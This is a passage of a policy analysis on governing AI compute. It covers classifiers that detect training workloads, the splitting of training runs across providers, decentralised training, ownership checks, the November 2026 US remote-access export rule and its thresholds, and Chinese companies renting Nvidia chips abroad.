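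Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure in which a provider first lists the types of cluster it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few. It runs known workloads on them and records what each looks like. Customers who want such a cluster declare how they intend to use it, and the provider compares their declarations with automatic readings. Staff investigate if the readings are unclear.

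Before 2024, researchers had sorted AI workloads by type of model with about 95% accuracy, using a public dataset from a supercomputer at MIT. Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers in such studies had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' work would be more varied. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

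Two tests in 2026 did somewhat better at telling whether a chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine basic readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200, a later version of the H100. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in the classifier's training data.

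These methods work because training involves more steps than inference. During training, a chip runs the model forwards to get an output, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward step. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text, and its power use follows a different pattern.

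A classifier that is 98% accurate can still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. Suppose a provider had 1,000 customers, ten of whom were training models, and the classifier's error rates were the same for whole customers as for the half-minute windows used in the tests. It would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the others, so three in four alarms would be false. The provider could do better by watching each customer for weeks instead of half a minute. It could also ignore customers without a very large cluster, which would leave few to investigate.

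Detection was less reliable when the researchers deliberately disguised training as other work. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, where the disguises exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, the detection rate was between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught 48% to 88% of cases of their most difficult disguise, and at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at it. A disguise they had not thought of might evade detection more often. But the disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would raise the cost of the Grok 4-sized run from $700 million to roughly $1 billion to $2.3 billion.

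All these tests were tiny compared with a frontier run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight in one machine. It would take about 18,000 such machines to hold 146,000 chips. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, because chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs on several chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre, but it uses simulated power readings because real ones were not available. Nobody has yet published a test on a real cluster of frontier size.

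Rahman and Tajdari's method also needs readings that nobody has tampered with. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider runs the software that controls the machine and can take the readings itself. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, so the provider has to rely more on network traffic and power use. A government that does not trust the provider would need chips with tamper-resistant readings, or its own sensors inside the data centre, which a foreign operator might not let it install.

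Providers would have to keep updating their classifiers as training methods changed. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model produces many answers and learns from how well each one scores. Much of the computing is therefore inference, even though its purpose is training.

Classification matters less if a rule limits the total computing a customer may use, because no training run can use more than that total. Classification would then mainly serve to spare companies with large inference services from restrictions meant for developers.

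### Splitting a run

A developer could try to divide a training run among several accounts or providers so that no single bill crossed a reporting threshold. Bank customers have done something similar. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers avoided these reports by splitting large sums over several days or accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

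A developer could also hide its identity by renting through a shell company, which exists mainly on paper and conceals its real owner, or through an intermediary that rents chips from a provider and lets others use them. The provider would then see what looks like a legitimate local business. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a provider's many apparently separate customers may all be working for one actor. This assumption is sensible when a government may be behind the deception, but excessive for most commercial fraud.

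Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to split the training of the most advanced models among providers. They argue that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the size of current models, a developer of the next generation would have to divide its run among more than ten providers. There may not be that many with enough chips, and the developer would have to deal with all of them without attracting attention.

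This argument is strongest for a developer trying to overtake the leaders. A follower might settle for a run two or three times the threshold, which would require only three or four providers. It could use even fewer if a provider failed to notice that several accounts belonged to the same customer.

To stay under a lower threshold, a developer would have to split a training run into more and smaller parts. Keeping every part of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run below 10^26 would take at least six parts, each using up to 29,000 H100s for 100 days. With a threshold of 10^25, it would take more than 50 parts, each using up to 2,900 H100s for 100 days. Managing 50 contracts under different names would take considerable work, and each would still be worth up to $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. But many more providers can supply 2,900 chips than 29,000, so each part would be easier to place, and regulators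 would have to supervise more companies.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude that providers and regulators could probably detect split training runs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that these providers record basic data on each workload, check customers' identities, and report large workloads to each other or to a central body. Providers already collect much of the data, but Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing reports would need new laws and international cooperation.

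The assumption of fewer than ten providers looks weak for the companies that US export controls target. If the 15,000 chips that Tencent reportedly used through a Japanese provider were as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. Regional providers like this one are outside the small group of American cloud companies that people usually have in mind when they discuss frontier training. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers is not important, but each additional one has to cooperate.

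They assume that developers want to finish a training run within about 18 months, and they regard a run as effectively safe if evading detection would stretch it to three years or more, because the frontier will have moved on by then. They do not claim to be able to prevent a determined developer from ever training a frontier model. Their definition of success would therefore serve a government that wants to keep a rival behind, but it would not satisfy one that wants to keep a particular capability out of the rival's hands for good.

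### Training over long distances

Dividing a run among sites that work at the same time is technically difficult because the chips in a large run must frequently combine their results. Chips in different cities may spend much of their time waiting for data, which is why developers prefer one building with very fast connections.

Developers have reduced this problem. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one developer uses several of its own or its provider's clusters. In decentralised training, many contributors lend their chips to a common project. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that both could make training runs easier to split and harder to detect or shut down.

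The largest training runs split across sites so far come from companies that control every site. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and Epoch AI estimated that the run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Google owned the data centres and had a fast private network between them. A customer secretly renting from several providers would not have such a network.

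Decentralised runs have been much smaller. According to Seferis and Fist, early experiments trained models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters on four servers of eight H100s each. The sites exchanged about 500 times less data than in standard training, and the models performed about as well. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s at once across three continents. It reported that the chips were computing 83% of the time, compared with 96% when they were all in the United States. In 2025 the AI company Nous Research began a decentralised run for a 40-billion-parameter model.

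Training a model takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. Seferis and Fist also use this common approximation. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Grok 4's training run was about 8,000 times larger.

The loss of efficiency alone would not deter a rich developer. If chips were working 83% of the time, a run would take about a fifth more chip-hours, adding $140 million to a $700 million bill. It is less certain that the technique works at all on a much larger scale. Seferis and Fist wrote that nobody yet knew how efficient it would be for frontier models. Decentralised training is therefore a greater worry for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP than for one at the frontier. Even a run of 10^25 FLOP, though, would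 use well over 100 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

### Putting the pieces together

Ownership checks are the most direct response to shell companies. A provider that traces its customers to the people who control them can add up the accounts each person controls, even if they are under different names. Few customers rent thousands of chips, so Heim and colleagues think providers could investigate each of these customers closely. They point to banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients. Even without a close investigation, a new company with no known business that wants to spend $14 million on computing should attract attention.

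These checks depend partly on public records. Starting in January 2024, a US law required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, which Egan and Heim hoped would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI can produce convincing fake identity documents.

Ownership checks raise fairly modest privacy concerns if they apply only to large customers. Providers would hold sensitive details about some directors and owners, much as banks already do. Checks on every customer, like those the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would affect far more people. Ownership checks also raise a competition concern, because the costs would fall more heavily on small providers and strengthen the largest cloud companies. A high threshold would also reduce this problem, because many small providers would have no customers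 above it.

Ownership checks by one provider cannot reveal that the same customer has also rented chips elsewhere. Providers would have to share information to detect this. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued that a government programme for sharing this information could catch training runs split across providers, since few companies rent out computing on a large scale. Seferis and Fist make the same assumption, and it has the same weakness outside the United States.

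Cloud providers may also break US antitrust law if they tell each other who their customers are and how much each one buys, because they could use this information to fix prices or divide up the market. Egan and Heim recommend that US antitrust authorities issue guidance on sharing information about computing, similar to their existing guidance on cybersecurity, which says that properly designed exchanges of information about threats are unlikely to cause concern. Providers could instead report to a regulator, which would keep most commercial information away from rivals.

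Egan and Heim suggest protecting privacy with private set intersection, a technique that would let two providers find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others. It could expose a customer that used the same name with both. It would miss a customer that used two different shell companies, unless both providers had already traced the real owner, so it can only supplement ownership checks.

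A provider can easily add up a customer's usage across sites if it runs them all. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 has a provision on linked data centres. If several providers run the sites, somebody would have to compare their records. Providers measure the data entering and leaving their clusters, and Heim and colleagues think the amount and timing of this traffic could reveal that machines elsewhere were taking part in the same run. This evidence would be weaker for newer training methods that exchange less data.

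Comparing traffic records raises stronger objections than comparing names. The records can reveal whom a company works with and when it is developing something new, which competitors would like to know. European privacy law also limits the use of personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, and the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would pass some of the information to Washington. This might work for a German customer of an American provider, but not for a Chinese customer, whose government is not an ally and has no reason to take part.

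Any of these measures would fail if providers had little reason to carry them out. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, other banks began to file many more reports, and customers tried harder to evade reporting.

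## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule gives foreign data centres a strong reason to check their customers, because a data centre that cannot show who rents its chips may be unable to buy more. BIS published it on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, while BIS was still inviting comments. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gives examples of the AI uses it fears, including more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (BIS now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

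Although these dangers depend on what a customer does with AI, the rule is based mainly on where the customer is headquartered and how many chips it can use.

### Who needs a licence

The central provision, a new § 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

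The sender may be a chipmaker, a distributor, a server manufacturer or the data centre itself. Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. A seller that knows about the plan needs a licence before it ships the chips. If the Japanese company instead has only local customers at first and accepts the Shanghai company a year later, it needs a licence of its own, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer even though the chips don't move. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that foreign data centres run by American companies get no exception.

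Buying a server from a non-American manufacturer does not avoid the rule. Export controls normally exempt a foreign product if its American content is below a certain share, but this exemption does not cover Nvidia chips that the sender knows are intended for a restricted use. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence, whatever the company knew before.

BIS says it will review licence applications under § 744.24 case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. This policy is more lenient than the one for selling the best chips to China. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), BIS reviews direct sales to Chinese users case by case only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H100 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about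 36,000, so applications to sell it face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company therefore seems to have a better chance of renting B200s in Japan than of buying them. This fits Egan and Heim's argument that renting leaves more control with the supplier, though much depends on the conditions BIS attaches to its licences.

### What a seller is presumed to know

"Knowledge" has its usual export-law meaning here, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. Before the rule, a seller could reduce its legal risk by not asking. BIS now expects the seller to get information about the data centre's own customer checks and to be able to produce it later. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

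This presumption addresses the problem that providers may have little reason to investigate a profitable customer. A provider in Malaysia or Japan may not fear an American fine, but it needs chips. The checks still start with the provider's account of its customers, so a dishonest provider could give the seller convincing but false records.

Sellers must check whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But this information does not quite match the test for needing a licence, which refers to the headquarters of a company or its ultimate parent. If a Chinese founder controls a Singapore-based company through special voting shares, the seller has to find out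 about the founder, but it is less clear whether the rule covers the company. Holland & Knight think BIS may be treating control, as well as ownership, as a sign of who the ultimate parent is. The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the rule as covering any company that people or entities in the restricted countries own or control.

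Checking direct customers is not enough either, because BIS says the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the computing power to train models for a covered company, takes part in that training, or provides models to such a company. The first two cases address a loophole in which a Chinese developer pays a Singaporean contractor to rent the chips and do the training. The third is much wider. Read literally, it could include a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells a chatbot to an airline in Beijing, even though the airline has no access to the chips and buys only a tiny share of their output.

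A data centre usually has no contract with its customers' customers and cannot see who they are. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects data centres to rewrite contracts with their customers, who may then have to rewrite contracts with their own customers. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten suggests contracts in which customers promise not to resell computing power to restricted companies and allow the data centre to audit them and suspend the service. Katten also advises banks that lend to data centres to make similar checks.

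A company that ships chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This makes it harder for a foreign operator to claim ignorance of American law.

### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that provided a "significant" volume of computing power to covered companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the data centre must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though it probably means more than 12 million TPP. A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", so its most immediate risk is losing access to new chips.

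The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for a shopper. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. To qualify, a system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and must not generate new content. A supplier using the exemption must report details to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks made.

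This exemption is the only part of § 744.24 that lets a covered company rent more than the threshold because of what it does with the chips, and it is difficult to verify. Companies train recommender systems as well as run them, so a classifier that only separates training from other work would not reveal whether a customer was also training a chatbot. The word "exclusively" makes such a use a breach, but someone still has to detect it. Katten also point out that the preamble contradicts the regulation. Under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the regulation itself exempts them.

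### Does the threshold count companies separately?

Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Each company is below the threshold if it applies to them separately, but the data centre's total is more than six times the threshold if it applies to them together.

BIS does not settle whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. The summary of the rule refers to supplying "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but the fuller description in the preamble says "an entity". The definition of aggregate TPP explains how to add up chips but not customers. WilmerHale describe the threshold as counting the access that "companies" receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten describe it as access for "a" company and advise data centres to keep a total for each group of related customers. Herbert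 Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that the rule does not clearly resolve the question.

The combined reading seems somewhat more likely, because BIS says it is concerned with data centres that supply large volumes of computing power to companies from these countries. A combined count would also be harder to evade through shell companies. The case for counting customers separately is that unrelated companies do not normally pool their chips to train one model, so ten small customers are less of a concern than one large one. A cautious data centre operator will add its covered customers together until BIS says otherwise.

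On either reading, BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings in the same cloud. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

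However, the threshold does not apply to the total a covered company rents from unconnected data centres. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent providers, 7,000 in all, without any of them needing a licence under § 744.24. If it used them together for one training run, BIS might argue that the customer's own software had linked the data centres. But each provider would know only about its own 700 chips unless the customer told it about the others or the providers compared records. If the customer used the ten clusters for separate experiments or for inference, nothing would link them.

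### Twelve million TPP in practice

The National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, to exceed the threshold. It takes only 334 of the newer B200s, or 223 of the still newer B300s. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks also exceed it. Because TPP rises with a chip's speed, a customer cannot get around the threshold by switching to faster chips.

Dividing the threshold of 12 million by the bit length of 16 gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the hardware would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the 31.5 million seconds in a year. The table shows how long some training runs would take on that much hardware.

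| Training run | Size | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million GPU-hours | about 5 months |
| GPT-4 scale | 10^25 FLOP | about 13 months |
| Reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 FLOP | about 10.6 years |
| Grok 4 scale | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 53 years |

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but about the same computing speed. On 758 chips, that training would take about 3,700 hours, or 154 days. The reported figure leaves out earlier experiments. If development takes two to four times as much computing as the final run, as Egan and Heim estimate, the whole project would take 10 to 20 months.

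The yearly total is higher for a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast with no change in its TPP, so the total could approach 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year, although developers rarely get the full speedup. Even at that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 26 years.

A covered company can therefore train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 without any of its suppliers needing a licence under § 744.24, but it cannot realistically train one on the scale of Grok 4 that way at a single data centre. Large existing rentals are well above the threshold. If the 15,000 chips that Tencent reportedly used through a Japanese provider were as fast as H100s, their combined computing power was about 20 times the threshold.

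The threshold is also low compared with earlier American rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. The comparison is rough because the Diffusion Rule's figure limited deliveries of chips, which a customer could add to each year, while the new threshold limits how much computing power covered companies can use at any one time. The new threshold is lower and does not grow each year, but it applies only to covered companies, while the Diffusion Rule would have affected customers in most of the world.

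### A limit on hardware

§ 744.24 limits the hardware a customer can use, not the total work the customer does, so it can treat small jobs more strictly than large ones. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, although it can do only about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it rents 750 for a year, it stays below the threshold but can do about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 275 times as much.

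A limit of this kind is easier to apply than a limit on total FLOP, because a provider needs to know only who its customers are and how many chips they have. The drawback of this simplicity is that the rule restricts a covered company whether it uses 2,000 H100s to serve a popular chatbot or to train a new model. BIS openly accepts this, saying it wants to control computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models.

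Counting is harder when customers share machines or rent them by the hour. A company might use 200 H100s on most days and 900 on a few. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and advises them to document it.

The threshold will stay at 12 million TPP until BIS changes it, however much the largest training runs grow. If they grow, covered companies below the threshold will fall further behind in computing power, but better algorithms will let them train more capable models each year with the same 757 H100s. The fixed hardware threshold therefore works more like a limit on how close these companies can get to the frontier than a limit on what their models can do, although BIS justifies the rule largely by citing dangerous capabilities.

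The rule also depends mainly on where a customer is based, not on what it does. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s to improve weather forecasts needs its provider to have a licence. A company in an unrestricted country that wants the same chips to design a pathogen falls outside § 744.24, although the older controls on assisting weapons work might apply if the provider knew. Nationality is much easier to verify than purpose, and a government worried about a rival state may reasonably use it as a proxy, but it is of very little help in identifying terrorists.

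The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The National Law Review explains that § 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and installing a chip in Texas is none of these. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without the provider needing a licence under the rule, while the same rental in Tokyo would be about 13 times over the threshold. The US government can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Tokyo, but only if it has a reason to look, and the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed for American providers in 2024 never became final. The omission results from how export law is structured and is hard to justify given the rule's purpose. The Remote Access Security Act's definition could also cover chips on American soil.

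### The 50% test

The preamble also contains a second test for rentals, which BIS says has been law since 2023. BIS now says that the words "for an entity" in its October 2023 rule include chips for a data centre where a covered company is the direct or indirect buyer or the "exclusive or primary" remote user. A primary user is one that uses more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power.

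The 50% test depends on a customer's share of the data centre, and the 12-million threshold depends on the amount of computing power. The two tests can give different results, as these invented cases with a single Chinese customer show.

| Data centre's size | Rented to the Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 60 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 700 | No | No |
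| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

The 50% test has no minimum size, so it can restrict a rental of 60 chips in a small data centre and allow a rental of 4,000 in a large one. The test makes little sense as a measure of danger, but is easier to understand as an interpretation of the word "for", since an operator whose data centre mainly serves one customer arguably bought the chips for that customer.

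A customer who rents one "bare metal" server out of hundreds should not meet the test, because the preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, refers to the primary user of "the data center computing capacity". Steptoe wonders whether the test also covers such rentals, since it describes the test as applying to the primary user of an item, and the customer is the primary user of the rented server.

### Were past rentals already unlawful?

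BIS presents the 50% test as an interpretation of the 2023 rule, which implies that some rentals before November 2026 broke the law. It says the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the restricted company receives the chips, and that companies that violated it should report themselves.

The wording of the 2023 rule allows this reading. The claim covers only chips bought for a restricted company or for a data centre that mainly served one, not every rental to a Chinese customer.

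The history gives BIS's claim much less support. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), interprets the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 to mean that export controls did not bar remote access before the new rule. In 2023, BIS also asked for public advice on regulating cloud services, which counts against its claim.

BIS's guidance of May 2025 supports the same conclusion. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS said that supplying chips to cloud providers to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If a large share of such business had already been unlawful regardless of use, the guidance was an obvious place for BIS to say so. BIS could answer that the guidance dealt with a different control and did not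 list every rule that might apply.

Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review openly mocks them. But a data centre that has spent two years serving one large Chinese customer still has to decide whether to report itself. Doing so might earn it lenient treatment, but it would also volunteer evidence of a violation that a court might not recognise. If it stays silent, BIS might investigate anyway. Katten recommend talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

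### The dispute over BIS's authority

According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be trying to regulate services that foreign companies provide from outside the US. The firm doubts whether the 2018 Act, which gives BIS control over items, authorises all of the rule. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and that Congress had not passed the bill. BIS presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", because a company barred from receiving the chips can get much the same benefit by renting them.

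BIS's legal position is strongest in the part of the rule that covers sellers shipping new chips, because the shipment is clearly an export or re-export. BIS has long made licences depend on what the recipient intends to do with an item, so a data centre would have little basis for arguing that BIS lacks the power to ask who will use the chips.

The case is weaker when a data centre that already owns its chips takes on a Chinese customer. BIS relies on treating a change of use as an in-country transfer, and serving a Shanghai company could count as a new use. But the use arguably has not changed, because the data centre is still renting out computing power, a service that the 2009 opinion said sends no item to the customer.

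The 90-day requirement for existing services seems to have the weakest legal basis. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer since 2024, nothing is exported or transferred in February 2027, and the use stays the same. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS may not need a convincing legal basis, because it can refuse to license future shipments to a data centre that ignores the deadline, and its power over new shipments is not in serious doubt. That threat may be as effective as a clear legal duty for an operator that plans to expand.

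The rule's origin adds to the uncertainty. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own rules, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

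Wiley's lawyers think the rule significantly narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without overturning it. In most cases, the controls still don't cover renting a Chinese company ordinary servers or a few hundred AI chips in a data centre with many other customers.

### Licences for named countries

BIS also introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. According to Holland & Knight, chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, except in transactions among certain pre-approved companies. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

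These licences are required regardless of who rents the chips, and no threshold applies. A Malaysian company that wants 50 H100s for local hospitals needs a licence. The five-country requirement does not apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the supplier reports to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than its Malaysian competitors, although § 744.24 still applies to its Chinese customers.

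The licences mainly target smuggling, but they also strengthen the controls on renting. In these countries, BIS does not have to show that a seller knew about a restricted customer, because every non-exempt shipment needs its approval. According to Steptoe, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

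In the week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would help to reveal missing chips, since a data centre that had secretly shipped half its chips to China would use less electricity than expected. They would not show who was renting the remaining chips.

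China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning puts host countries in an awkward position, because the data centres that need American chips may also need Chinese customers.

### Nvidia's condition

Nvidia had set its own limit before BIS acted. It emerged in early November that the company would not supply data centres that did most of their business with Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* puts the maximum Chinese share at 49%. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says at least 51% of revenue must come from outside China, while NDTV Profit describes the limit in terms of chips rented. The difference matters if Chinese customers pay more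 per chip, because they could then provide half of a data centre's revenue while using much less than half of its hardware.

Nvidia's condition is far looser than § 744.24 for large data centres. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and still satisfy Nvidia, but that is more than six times BIS's threshold if BIS counts the companies together. The condition can be stricter for small data centres. Nvidia would refuse to sell to an operator that rents all of its 600 H100s to six Chinese companies in equal shares, but neither of BIS's tests seems to apply, because the total is below 12 million TPP and no company uses more than half.

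A supplier's condition has advantages over a regulation. Nvidia needs no statutory authority to choose its customers, and its refusal to sell can take effect immediately in any country. But Nvidia loses sales when it enforces the condition, and can drop it whenever it likes.

### Unfinished business

The rule was still in force unchanged in early December 2026, and BIS was taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and how computing power is added up as key issues for companies to raise. Congress was considering its own restrictions on remote access in the annual defence bill, which could remove some of the doubt about BIS's authority. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that President Trump recently spoke of possibly restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it was unclear whether this would become policy.

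Data centres with existing Chinese customers need their licences only four weeks after the comment period ends. Unless BIS issues guidance sooner, many will have to decide whether to keep those customers before knowing how BIS will count them.

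## Keeping a rival behind the frontier

Restrictions on renting can hold a rival back only if its leading developers depend on rented chips. By 2026, several leading Chinese developers did. The evidence for particular deals is uneven because much of it comes from unnamed newspaper sources.

### Who rented the chips

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the best-documented renter of AI chips. In January 2025 it reportedly planned to spend $7 billion on renting Nvidia chips outside China, according to Verdict's *ByteDance devising $7bn cloud-based GPU strategy*. The provider Aolani has leased H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a plan to add about 36,000 B200s, worth around $2.5 billion. This addition would be more than 100 times the threshold in the US rule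 of November 2026. The size of the deal comes from unnamed sources, but Nvidia said publicly that ByteDance could legally use such a cluster if it was built in compliance with export controls.

Tencent's Japanese provider is Datasection, which recently moved from marketing services into data centres. According to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, Datasection has reserved most of its first 15,000 chips for Tencent for three years, through an intermediary in Tokyo. Datasection mentions only a "large customer". The chips are B200s and B300s, which are faster than H100s, so 15,000 of them come to at least 45 times the threshold.

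Smaller companies also rented chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia in a deal worth around $100 million. The Indonesian operator allegedly bought the chips after securing INF Tech as a customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American*. BIS now says its 2023 rule could already cover purchases made in that order, if the customer uses more than half of the data centre.

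The claims about Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are harder to assess. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. He published no evidence, and Moonshot did not comment, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). Moonshot needed a licence under the 2023 rule if it bought the servers, but probably not if it only rented them. CNBC's sources also described talks to rent 8,000 or more chips in Europe, mainly to serve users, but none knew of a completed deal.

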